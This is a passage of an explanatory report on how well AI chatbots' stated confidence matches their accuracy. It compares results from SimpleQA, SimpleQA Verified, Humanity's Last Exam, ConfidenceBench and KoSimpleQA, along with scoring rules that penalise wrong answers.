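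People show the same pattern. *Overconfidence* reports an experiment with 150 people in which hard general-knowledge questions produced the most overconfidence and easy ones produced underconfidence. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that psychologists interpreting this pattern had paid too little attention to regression and two other statistical effects. One occurs at the ends of the scale, since someone who gets every question wrong can only err by being too confident. The other occurs because overconfidence is measured as confidence minus accuracy, so it rises automatically when accuracy falls, unless confidence falls as much.

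*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) works out the mathematical conditions for the effect and concludes that all types of judges show it almost all the time. Finding it in chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they form their confidence the way people do.

Regression explains why the gap changes with difficulty, but not why a model is overconfident on average. On LifeEval, the chat models' confidence varied too little with difficulty and was also too high, by about 14 points across the whole range of difficulty. The reasoning models were slightly underconfident on the same questions.

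### Do people and chatbots lower their estimates after a hard test?

A person or chatbot taking a hard test can notice that it is hard. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and chatbots to predict how many questions they would get right, and afterwards to estimate how many they had got right. They ran five studies, two of them on factual questions.

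One of these studies used trivia with numerical answers that were difficult to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 Major League Baseball season (69 did). The other used questions about an unnamed American university, based mostly on unpublished data such as the average grades of its sports teams. In both studies, 110 people took the test once and each chatbot took it 100 times. Participants saw the right answers to three practice questions but got no feedback on the rest, so any change in their estimates had to come from the experience of answering.

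| | Trivia: predicted | Trivia: right, of 22 | Trivia: estimated after | University: predicted | University: right, of 30 | University: estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
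| Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Each question had two options, so guessing would get half right. People did little better than that, and they lowered their estimates after both tests. ChatGPT's estimates hardly changed, and Gemini's rose even though it did worse than chance on the trivia. Claude Sonnet, the most accurate, also raised its estimates, which moved them closer to its true score on the trivia but further from it on the university questions. Claude Haiku lowered its estimates both times, and they ended closer to its true scores.

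Gemini did worst in a third study, which used a drawing game similar to Pictionary. It predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon's article about the research, Bittel writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. This is too strong, given Haiku's results. Adjusting also didn't always help people. On the trivia, their average prediction was almost exactly right, but their later estimate was below the score that guessing would produce.

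Cash and colleagues suggest that people, unlike chatbots, can draw on the experience of answering, such as how hard an answer was to recall. If so, this experience helped people judge their total score more than it helped them judge individual answers. Their confidence in each answer had an AUROC of 0.50 on the trivia and 0.52 on the university questions, so it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chatbots' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65.

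### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

SimpleQA has faults besides its filter. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut its 4,326 questions to 1,000. They found many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Duplicates matter for calibration because they count the same weakness many times. A model that is always 90% sure of such dates but usually wrong would add over a hundred overconfident answers.

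The researchers kept only one question per source document and removed others with very similar wording or meaning, which left 2,664 questions. They then removed 809 more because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. After balancing topics and answer types, they had 1,218.

They checked these questions against their sources and dropped another 145, either because the question was ambiguous or because the sources disagreed. That is 12%, well above the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated were faulty. They also corrected some reference answers, including dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

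SimpleQA Verified accepts numerical answers within an explicit range, whereas OpenAI's original SimpleQA required them to be correct to the last significant figure. For example, SimpleQA's answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, so the original grader marked a reply of 8,333 incorrect. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still have to be exact, while very large numbers can be off by about 5%.

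These corrections to questions and answers raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 58.4%, so bad questions and strict grading had made the model look less accurate than it was, but only by about four points.

SimpleQA Verified does not remove the selection problem, because Haas and colleagues also kept hard questions on purpose. When several questions shared a source, they chose one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, if there was one. At the end, they discarded 73 questions that all three had answered correctly. This last step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4% to 55.6%, so that model must have answered nearly all of the 73 correctly, although it was not used for the filter. Models evidently get many of the same questions right, so removing questions that some models answered correctly also lowers the scores of others.

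### How much of the SimpleQA gap can selection explain?

Wei and colleagues do not report how many questions the trainers discarded, but we can work out how many it would take to explain the whole gap between confidence and accuracy. In Chhikara's test, GPT-4o got about 35% of the SimpleQA questions right, with an estimated average confidence of 80%. Suppose it would have got every discarded question right and stated 80% on those too. The trainers would have had to discard 225 questions for every 100 they kept for its overall accuracy to reach 80%. If it had stated 90% on the discarded questions, which were easier, the trainers would have had to discard 450. For GPT-4o-mini, which got about 8.5% right at roughly 83% confidence, the corresponding figures are about 440 and 745.

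Numbers like these aren't impossible, at least for GPT-4o, since trainers may have written many questions that proved too easy. But a model calibrated this way would state 80% or 90% confidence on questions it nearly always got right, and 80% on questions it usually got wrong. Its average confidence would match its overall accuracy only because underconfidence on easy questions offset overconfidence on hard ones, and someone who asked it a hard question would still get a misleading percentage.

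The second SimpleQA experiment suggests that choosing hard questions doesn't fully explain the overconfidence, at least for o1-preview. On the same filtered questions, how often the model gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct, but its stated percentages were too high.

GPT-4o's ECE was 0.315 on FaVIQ in Chhikara's results, compared with 0.450 on SimpleQA. If FaVIQ is a fair sample of what people ask when looking for information, SimpleQA's harder questions account for roughly 13 of the 45 points of calibration error, and the other 32 would have appeared without them.

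## Are the models of 2025 and 2026 better calibrated?

The SimpleQA results above come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models tend to have lower calibration errors when researchers ask them to state their confidence as a percentage. Much of the improvement comes from the models answering more questions correctly, but a few models also state confidence that fits their accuracy better.

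### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in a paper of the same name. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised the project. HLE now has 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts, mostly academics. The questions cover advanced mathematics and specialist knowledge from many subjects, so HLE tests reasoning as well as recall. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and 14% include an image. HLE is therefore a less direct test of factual recall than SimpleQA.

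Each model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, in a format based on OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt. Scale then calculates a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This is the variant of ECE that squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root. For the 100 answers scored earlier, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%, it is

RMS error = √(0.60 × (0.70 − 0.90)² + 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.60)²) = √0.028 = 0.167

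or about 17 on Scale's scale of 0 to 100. The ECE for the same answers was 0.16. With the same groups, RMS error is never lower than ECE, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

Every model tested when Humanity's Last Exam launched in January 2025 had a calibration error above 80 and got fewer than 10% of the questions right, according to the project's public leaderboard (Scale Labs, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In April, two new OpenAI reasoning models did much better. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) investigated why, and also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems on which they all did well.

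| Model | HLE: accuracy | HLE: confidence | HLE: RMS error | HLE: error with random confidence | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

The HLE calibration errors are one to three points lower than the difference between confidence and accuracy. That could not happen if all the figures covered the same answers, so small differences between models mean little.

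The error for o3 was less than half of o1's, mainly because o3 stated much lower confidence. But Han and colleagues also calculated what the error would be if each answer had a random confidence score between 0 and 100. o3 did no better than this, and the other three models did much worse. The researchers also plotted o3's confidence against its accuracy and saw no strong relationship. A model can have a low error even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, as in the earlier example of a model that states 62% every time.

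On GSM8K, o3 was underconfident. It got nearly everything right, but its stated confidence averaged 84%, so part of its improvement on HLE came from being less confident in general. Its confidence also varied somewhat with difficulty, averaging 29 points lower on HLE than on GSM8K, while o1's dropped only seven points.

The wording of the prompt also mattered for o3. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3's GSM8K error fell from 24 to 9, even though it never gave the explanation. The other models' errors didn't change.

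HLE's questions went through a filter like SimpleQA's, and we know how severe it was. Contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, of which about 13,000 were hard enough for the leading models of the time to reach human reviewers. If o1 had answered the other 57,000 correctly and stated 93% confidence on those too, its accuracy on all the submitted questions would be about 83%, and it would be overconfident by ten points instead of 85. That is the most generous assumption possible, but it shows that an error of 83 on HLE is weak evidence of how overconfident a model is on ordinary questions. Comparing models on the same HLE questions is more informative.

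### The leaderboard in 2026

By autumn 2026, the top model on Scale's leaderboard got 54.8% of questions right, with a calibration error of 39. Some well-known models from earlier in the year were less well calibrated. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's figures for February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% right with an error of 50, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% with an error of 46. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro got 31.6% with an error of 49, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got 24.4% with an error of 67.

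Greater accuracy could explain most of the large drop in calibration error from 80 to 40 or 50. On the autumn leaderboard, the 22 models that got fewer than 10% of the questions right averaged 6% accuracy and an error of 80. The 11 models with published errors that got more than 30% right averaged 41% accuracy and an error of 45. The stronger group's error is 35 points lower, which matches its 35-point lead in accuracy.

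As with the SimpleQA results, adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives a rough upper limit on average confidence, which is about 86% for both groups. The stronger models may have been nearly as confident as the weaker ones and right more often, but their confidence could also have been lower, since 86% is only a limit.

Accuracy can't explain all the differences in error between individual models, however. The models in second and third place both got about 46% right, but one had an error of 20 and the other 51. The model with the error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard, can't have stated an average confidence much above 67%. A model that got fewer than half as many questions right had an error of 34, which is still lower than 51.

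Mistakes in HLE's answer key may inflate the errors. The encyclopedia entry reports an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The HLE team partly replicated this finding. Researchers at Alibaba later released a corrected version of the exam, *HLE-Verified* (2026), because the original contained ambiguous questions and wrong answers. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, a model's measured accuracy would be at most ten points too low. That could account for half of an error of 20, but it would not explain an error of 50.

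### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ConfidenceBench to test 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. Some are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Others require precise arithmetic. A third category asks for a specific word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The last asks about things a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Only the questions about words test factual recall.

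Each model answered every question three times, and the table gives the average scores. The fourth column is calculated from each model's accuracy and shows the Brier score the model would have received if it had stated its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question. If a model's actual Brier score is lower, its stated percentages were better than that constant figure.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
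|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
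| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

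ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. On Brier score alone this is barely true, since Claude Opus 4.6 beats it only before rounding. But Gemini's score benefits from its higher accuracy. Compared with stating a constant figure, Opus's percentages improved its score by 0.079 and Gemini's improved its score by 0.040. That is better support for the researchers' conclusion than the near-tie at the top.

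The Claude results are also the best evidence here that newer models have improved at stating confidence, because greater accuracy can't explain the better scores. Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.5, but its ECE was about half as large. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a better Brier score (0.145 against 0.183).

Progress hasn't been uniform, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, had by far the worst calibration. It stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence on nearly every question, and its accuracy hardly varied with its confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite it as evidence that newer models aren't always better calibrated. But Flash-Lite is smaller and cheaper than the Gemini 2.5 models in the test, so its size may have more to do with its poor calibration than its release date does.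 In all three model lines where the researchers tested more than one version (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro), each new version had a better Brier score than the one before.

These results are tentative because the test is small. With 200 questions, a model's accuracy would vary by about three percentage points from one set of similar questions to another, and by about seven for a category of 50. The published error margins cover only how much scores changed when a model answered the same questions again. The questions are also private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents other researchers from checking them.

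The human comparison is based on one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. This person had the lowest ECE in the table and gained the most from varying their confidence, but results from one person with a search engine don't show how well people in general would do.

Two details of the method could also make the models look better calibrated. The prompt defines 25 as a random guess among four options, so the models have a suitable number for questions they can't answer. And when a model refused to answer, the researchers recorded a random answer with 25% confidence. Most refusals were on questions about words, often because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions. If it would otherwise have answered some of them wrongly with high confidence, refusing improved its score.

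Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench but an RMS error of 46 on HLE. The difference between the two measures is far too small to explain this gap. Opus got 76% of ConfidenceBench right and was slightly underconfident in all four categories, but it got 34% of HLE right and must have been very overconfident there. So the hard-easy effect persists in a model that did as well as any on ConfidenceBench.

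### KoSimpleQA

The closest repeat of SimpleQA's design is a South Korean study, *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025). Korean annotators wrote 938 short questions on Korean culture, from traditional holidays to television variety shows. Each question had to have one definite answer, and at least one of four leading models had to get it wrong. The researchers tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

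The most accurate model, HCX SEED 14B from the Korean company Naver, got 31.6% right. Its ECE was 0.615, counting only the questions it attempted. Google's Gemma 3 27B got 28.3% right with an ECE of 0.700, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B got 10.5% right with an ECE of 0.819. The models often stated nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers.

Adding ECE to accuracy again gives an estimate of average confidence, which is between 86% and 98% for the largest model in each of the seven families, although their accuracy on attempted questions ranged from 5.5% to 33.6%. Ko and colleagues found that more accurate models had lower calibration errors, as we would expect if all the models stated similarly high confidence. The overconfidence on SimpleQA is therefore not limited to English questions or American trivia. Chinese SimpleQA, which He and colleagues released in 2024, also included calibration plots,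 but Ko and colleagues note that it lacked a detailed numerical analysis.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models released since 2024 reason at length before they answer. On LifeEval, the reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, but studies of factual questions disagree about whether reasoning helps.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models, released between December 2024 and February 2025, on five sets of questions. They report that the models were typically overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and became more overconfident with deeper reasoning. They also describe the models as well calibrated on "knowledge-retrieval tasks". That description fits two older multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which were easy enough that every model got over 90% right and high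 confidence was usually justified. The models were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where all four got fewer than 40% right.

Mei and colleagues found that calibration error was lower on the tests where accuracy was higher. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four models. Nearly constant confidence would produce this pattern, as it seems to have done on SimpleQA.

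*Thinking Out Loud*, by Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), is more favourable to reasoning. On maths and science questions, models trained to reason were both more accurate and better calibrated than ordinary assistants built on the same base models. On factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company, but smaller reasoning models were mostly worse calibrated than their ordinary counterparts.

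The studies disagree partly over what "more reasoning" means. Zeng and colleagues compared models with different training, Ko and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same model, and Mei and colleagues gave o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a low, medium or high reasoning budget. The table shows some of their results in percentage points. As before, adding the changes in accuracy and ECE gives the approximate change in an overconfident model's average confidence.

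| Change | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | SimpleQA and FreshQA | +7.1 | −17.9 | −11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B to a version trained on R1's working | SimpleQA and FreshQA | −2.0 | +9.4 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B to a version trained on R1's working | SimpleQA and FreshQA | +0.1 | +4.9 | +5 |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning on | KoSimpleQA | +2.0 | −7.3 | −5 |
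| HCX SEED 14B with reasoning on | KoSimpleQA | +0.9 | −5.7 | −5 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B with reasoning on | KoSimpleQA | −1.1 | +9.0 | +8 |
| o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, low to high budget | GPQA (graduate-level science) | +10.8 | −5.5 | +5 |

The first three rows count only questions that both kinds of model attempted. The KoSimpleQA rows also leave out questions the model declined. FreshQA is a set of factual questions, some of which have false premises.

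On factual questions, reasoning changed accuracy only a little, so its effect on calibration depended mostly on whether confidence rose or fell. Confidence fell for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and HCX, and rose for the other three. The training method may explain this difference. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, while the two Qwen2.5 versions were trained to imitate examples of R1's reasoning. After other developers trained these two models further with reinforcement learning on maths or code, their ECE on the shared questions fell, slightly for the 14B model (0.692 to 0.684) and more for the 32B model (0.640 to 0.600). Ko and colleagues likewise suspect that EXAONE's training is why reasoning barely changed its accuracy.

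The last row shows how a model can become both more confident and better calibrated. On GPQA, a larger reasoning budget seems to have raised confidence by about five points, but accuracy rose by twice as much. On SimpleQA, a larger budget raised accuracy only slightly and ECE by considerably more. Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning improved calibration on average across all five sets, so their summary that it makes models more overconfident applies mainly to hard questions where it doesn't help them find the answer.

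A further analysis covered only questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning budget. On these, raising the budget from low to high increased expected calibration error (ECE) by seven points for o3-mini and by two for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals average confidence. Longer reasoning therefore made both models more confident in their wrong answers to these questions, but this result can't show whether their calibration worsened overall. ECE changed less for GPT-5, a newer model. On ConfidenceBench, it was 0.078 at low reasoning effort and 0.076 at high.

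Zeng and colleagues found that models were less confident after long reasoning than after short reasoning. This does not necessarily contradict Mei and colleagues, who changed the reasoning budget while keeping the questions the same. Zeng and colleagues compared different questions. Models tend to reason for longer on hard questions, and in that study accuracy fell along with confidence. A model could therefore be less sure on the questions that take it longest, and still become surer of any one answer if it has more time to reason.

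The prompt may also explain some of the disagreement. With the standard prompt, which asks for the answer and confidence together, DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.324, far better than DeepSeek-V3's 0.515. When Zeng and colleagues instead asked for the answer first and the confidence in a second message, R1's ECE rose to 0.551, worse than V3's 0.500.

Even with the standard prompt, R1 was hardly better than V3 at distinguishing its right SimpleQA answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.705 compared with 0.695. The six smaller models all scored between 0.61 and 0.63, whether or not they had been trained to reason. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, R1's AUROC was 0.942 and V3's was 0.798. A likely reason is that a model can check a calculation by working through it again, but reasoning helps much less with checking an uncertain name or date.

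## Does a model that knows more also know what it does not know?

The results above come from asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. Most users don't ask for one, so they see whether the chatbot answers or says it doesn't know. That choice depends on both how confident the model is and how confident it must be to answer, and most tests can't separate the two.

### The same accuracy from very different numbers of attempts

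In 2025, Haas and colleagues gave the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified to 13 models without search or other tools. With tools, models get nearly all of them right. The table gives the results in per cent. The columns for wrong answers and "correct minus wrong" were calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

| Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Correct given attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
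|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 99.3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 40.1 | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 34.4 | 62.6 | 35.5 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 96.4 | 32.7 | 63.7 | 33.9 | 33.3 | −31.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 54.1 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
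| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 27.8 | 69.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 | −41.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 42.8 | 24.6 | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 96.5 | 23.0 | 73.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 | −50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 18.7 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42.2 | 10.2 | 32.0 | 24.2 | 14.4 | −21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.0 | 10.2 | 73.8 | 12.1 | 11.1 | −63.6 |

GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%, yet each was right on about 54% of its attempts. Nine models in the table attempted at least 84% of the questions and four attempted between 34% and 42%, with none in between. Differences in how much the models know don't explain this split. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got the same number of questions right, but Flash Lite attempted twice as many. How often a model answers probably depends more on how its developer trained it.

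A model can change which questions it answers without any change in what it knows or how well it judges what it knows. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of being right on each of 400 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 600, and be able to tell which are which. If it answers everything, it gets 440 right, or 44% of its attempts. If it answers only the 400 easier ones, it gets 320 right, or 80% of its attempts.

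The tie at 54% accuracy on answered questions doesn't show whether GPT-5 or Opus 4 is the better judge of what it knows. We would need to know how Opus 4 would have done on the 64.5% of questions it declined. If it would have got them all wrong, it picked out every question it could answer, and declining raised its accuracy from 19% to 54%. If it would have got 54% of them right, its choices were no better than random. Both possibilities fit the published scores. GPT-5 declined so few questions that its scores are even weaker evidence about its judgment. It could have matched Opus 4's results, give or take sampling error, by answering a random 35.5% of the questions.

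Kumaran and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o chooses which questions to decline by having it answer the same questions twice, once with the option to decline and once without. If it would have chosen the same answers both times, their results imply that when it had to answer, it was right on about 60% of the questions it declined when it could, compared with 69% of the others. So it was not very good at choosing which questions to decline.

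The questions used for the table may be slightly unfair to some models. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had F-scores about four points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, while the average across all 13 models hardly changed. The filter for hard questions used GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model, so it would count against GPT-4o and probably against later Claude models too.

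### When does a guess raise the F-score?

SimpleQA ranks models by F-score, the harmonic mean of "correct" and "correct given attempted". Let C be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and A the share it attempts. Its "correct given attempted" is then C/A, and

F = 2 / (1/C + A/C) = 2C / (1 + A)

For GPT-5, this is 2 × 0.509 / 1.946, or 52.3%.

Now let the model guess on one more question, with a chance *q* of being right. On a test of N questions, A rises by 1/N and C rises by *q*/N on average. The guess raises the expected F-score if

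2(C + *q*/N) / (1 + A + 1/N) > 2C / (1 + A)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves *q*(1 + A) > C, or

*q* > C / (1 + A) = F/2

A guess therefore raises a model's F-score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Wei and colleagues show only that a guess with a better than even chance always helps, a point they credit to the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai. The real threshold is lower, because no model has an F-score of 100%. It was 26% for GPT-5, 14% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Claude 3 Haiku, which had an F-score of 8.2% in 2024. Models with lower F-scores can therefore gain from guesses that are less likely to be right.

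Opus 4 could have raised its F-score by answering all the questions it declined, if it would have got more than one in seven of them right. In the example of the 1,000 questions, answering only the easier 400 gives an F-score of 45.7%, slightly more than the 44% for answering everything. But if the chance of answering a harder question correctly were 25% instead of 20%, answering everything would give a higher score, 47%, even though three-quarters of the extra answers would be wrong.

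The F-score does give some credit for holding back. Plain accuracy gives none, so any guess with some chance of being right improves it.

### Charging for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues also describe a score without this loophole. A right answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *p* points. If I is the share of questions answered wrongly, the average score is

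S = C − *p*I

They did not fix a value for *p*, and the choice matters a great deal. The table scores their 2024 results under three penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Model, 2024 | F-score | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.8 | 18.7 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 7.8 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 | 10.9 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.3 | 5.1 | −13.4 | −309 |
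| o1-mini | 9.4 | −23.6 | −55.3 | −563 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9.2 | −4.0 | −13.6 | −168 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | −36.7 | −81.9 | −806 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.2 | −4.7 | −14.5 | −171 |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model that declines every question outscores all eight. GPT-4o drops from second place to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only 5% of the questions correctly. If a wrong answer loses nine points, Claude 3 Sonnet scores highest of the eight, mostly because it declined three-quarters of the questions.

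A model with a negative score can still have useful knowledge. With *p* = 1, GPT-4o scored −22.6, but it would have scored 38.2 if it had declined exactly the questions it got wrong. It could therefore have gained up to 61 points without learning any new facts.

Four of the 13 models on SimpleQA Verified have positive scores when the penalty *p* is 1, as the last column of the earlier table shows. At this penalty, Claude Opus 4 ranks fourth and GPT-4.1 seventh, the reverse of their ranks by F-score. Opus 4 overtakes GPT-5 when the penalty reaches about 1.16, but from about 1.18 both scores are negative, so a user should prefer no answers to either model's. On this test, a user should therefore prefer Opus 4's answers to both GPT-5's and no answers only in the narrow range between those two penalties.

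### Telling the model how sure it must be

None of these models was told the penalty for a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

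The penalty follows from the target. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Let *q* be the model's chance of being right and *t* the confidence target. Declining to answer scores 0, so answering is better when *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* > *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at a target of 90%. At a target of 0, mistakes carry no penalty and the model should always guess, as on an ordinary accuracy test.

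The paper's September 2025 text mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of about 67%. Over 100 answers, a model that is right 70% of the time would gain 10 points with a penalty of 2 but lose 20 with a penalty of 3.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the example from the first section, a model stated 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 42 were right, and 60% in another 40, of which 20 were right. With a target of 75%, it would give only the first 60 answers and score 42 − 18 × 3 = −12. If it had reported its actual accuracy, 70% and 50%, it would have declined all 100 questions and scored 0.

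Calibration alone isn't enough for a good score, however. With a target of 60%, each wrong answer loses 1.5 points. A model that stated 62% on all 100 answers would be calibrated, but it would give all of them and score 62 − 38 × 1.5 = 5. The model that reported 70% and 50% would give only the 60 answers it rated at 70% and score 42 − 18 × 1.5 = 15, gaining ten points from its discrimination.

Some human exams have long worked this way. Kalai and colleagues mention India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT, all of which deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so beforehand. They argue that announcing the threshold also makes rankings fairer. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model ranks first depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If it is explicit, one model can adapt and rank first at every threshold.

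This also suggests a test that doesn't require the model to state a percentage. Researchers can ask the same questions with several confidence targets and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the target rises, and whether its accuracy and error rates change as they should. Kalai and colleagues call success on this test "behavioural calibration" and leave open whether existing models have it. Their larger argument is that ordinary grading contributes to overconfidence by teaching models to guess.

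### Two small OpenAI models

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on the original SimpleQA.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. OpenAI uses the comparison to show that guessing raises accuracy a little and errors a lot.

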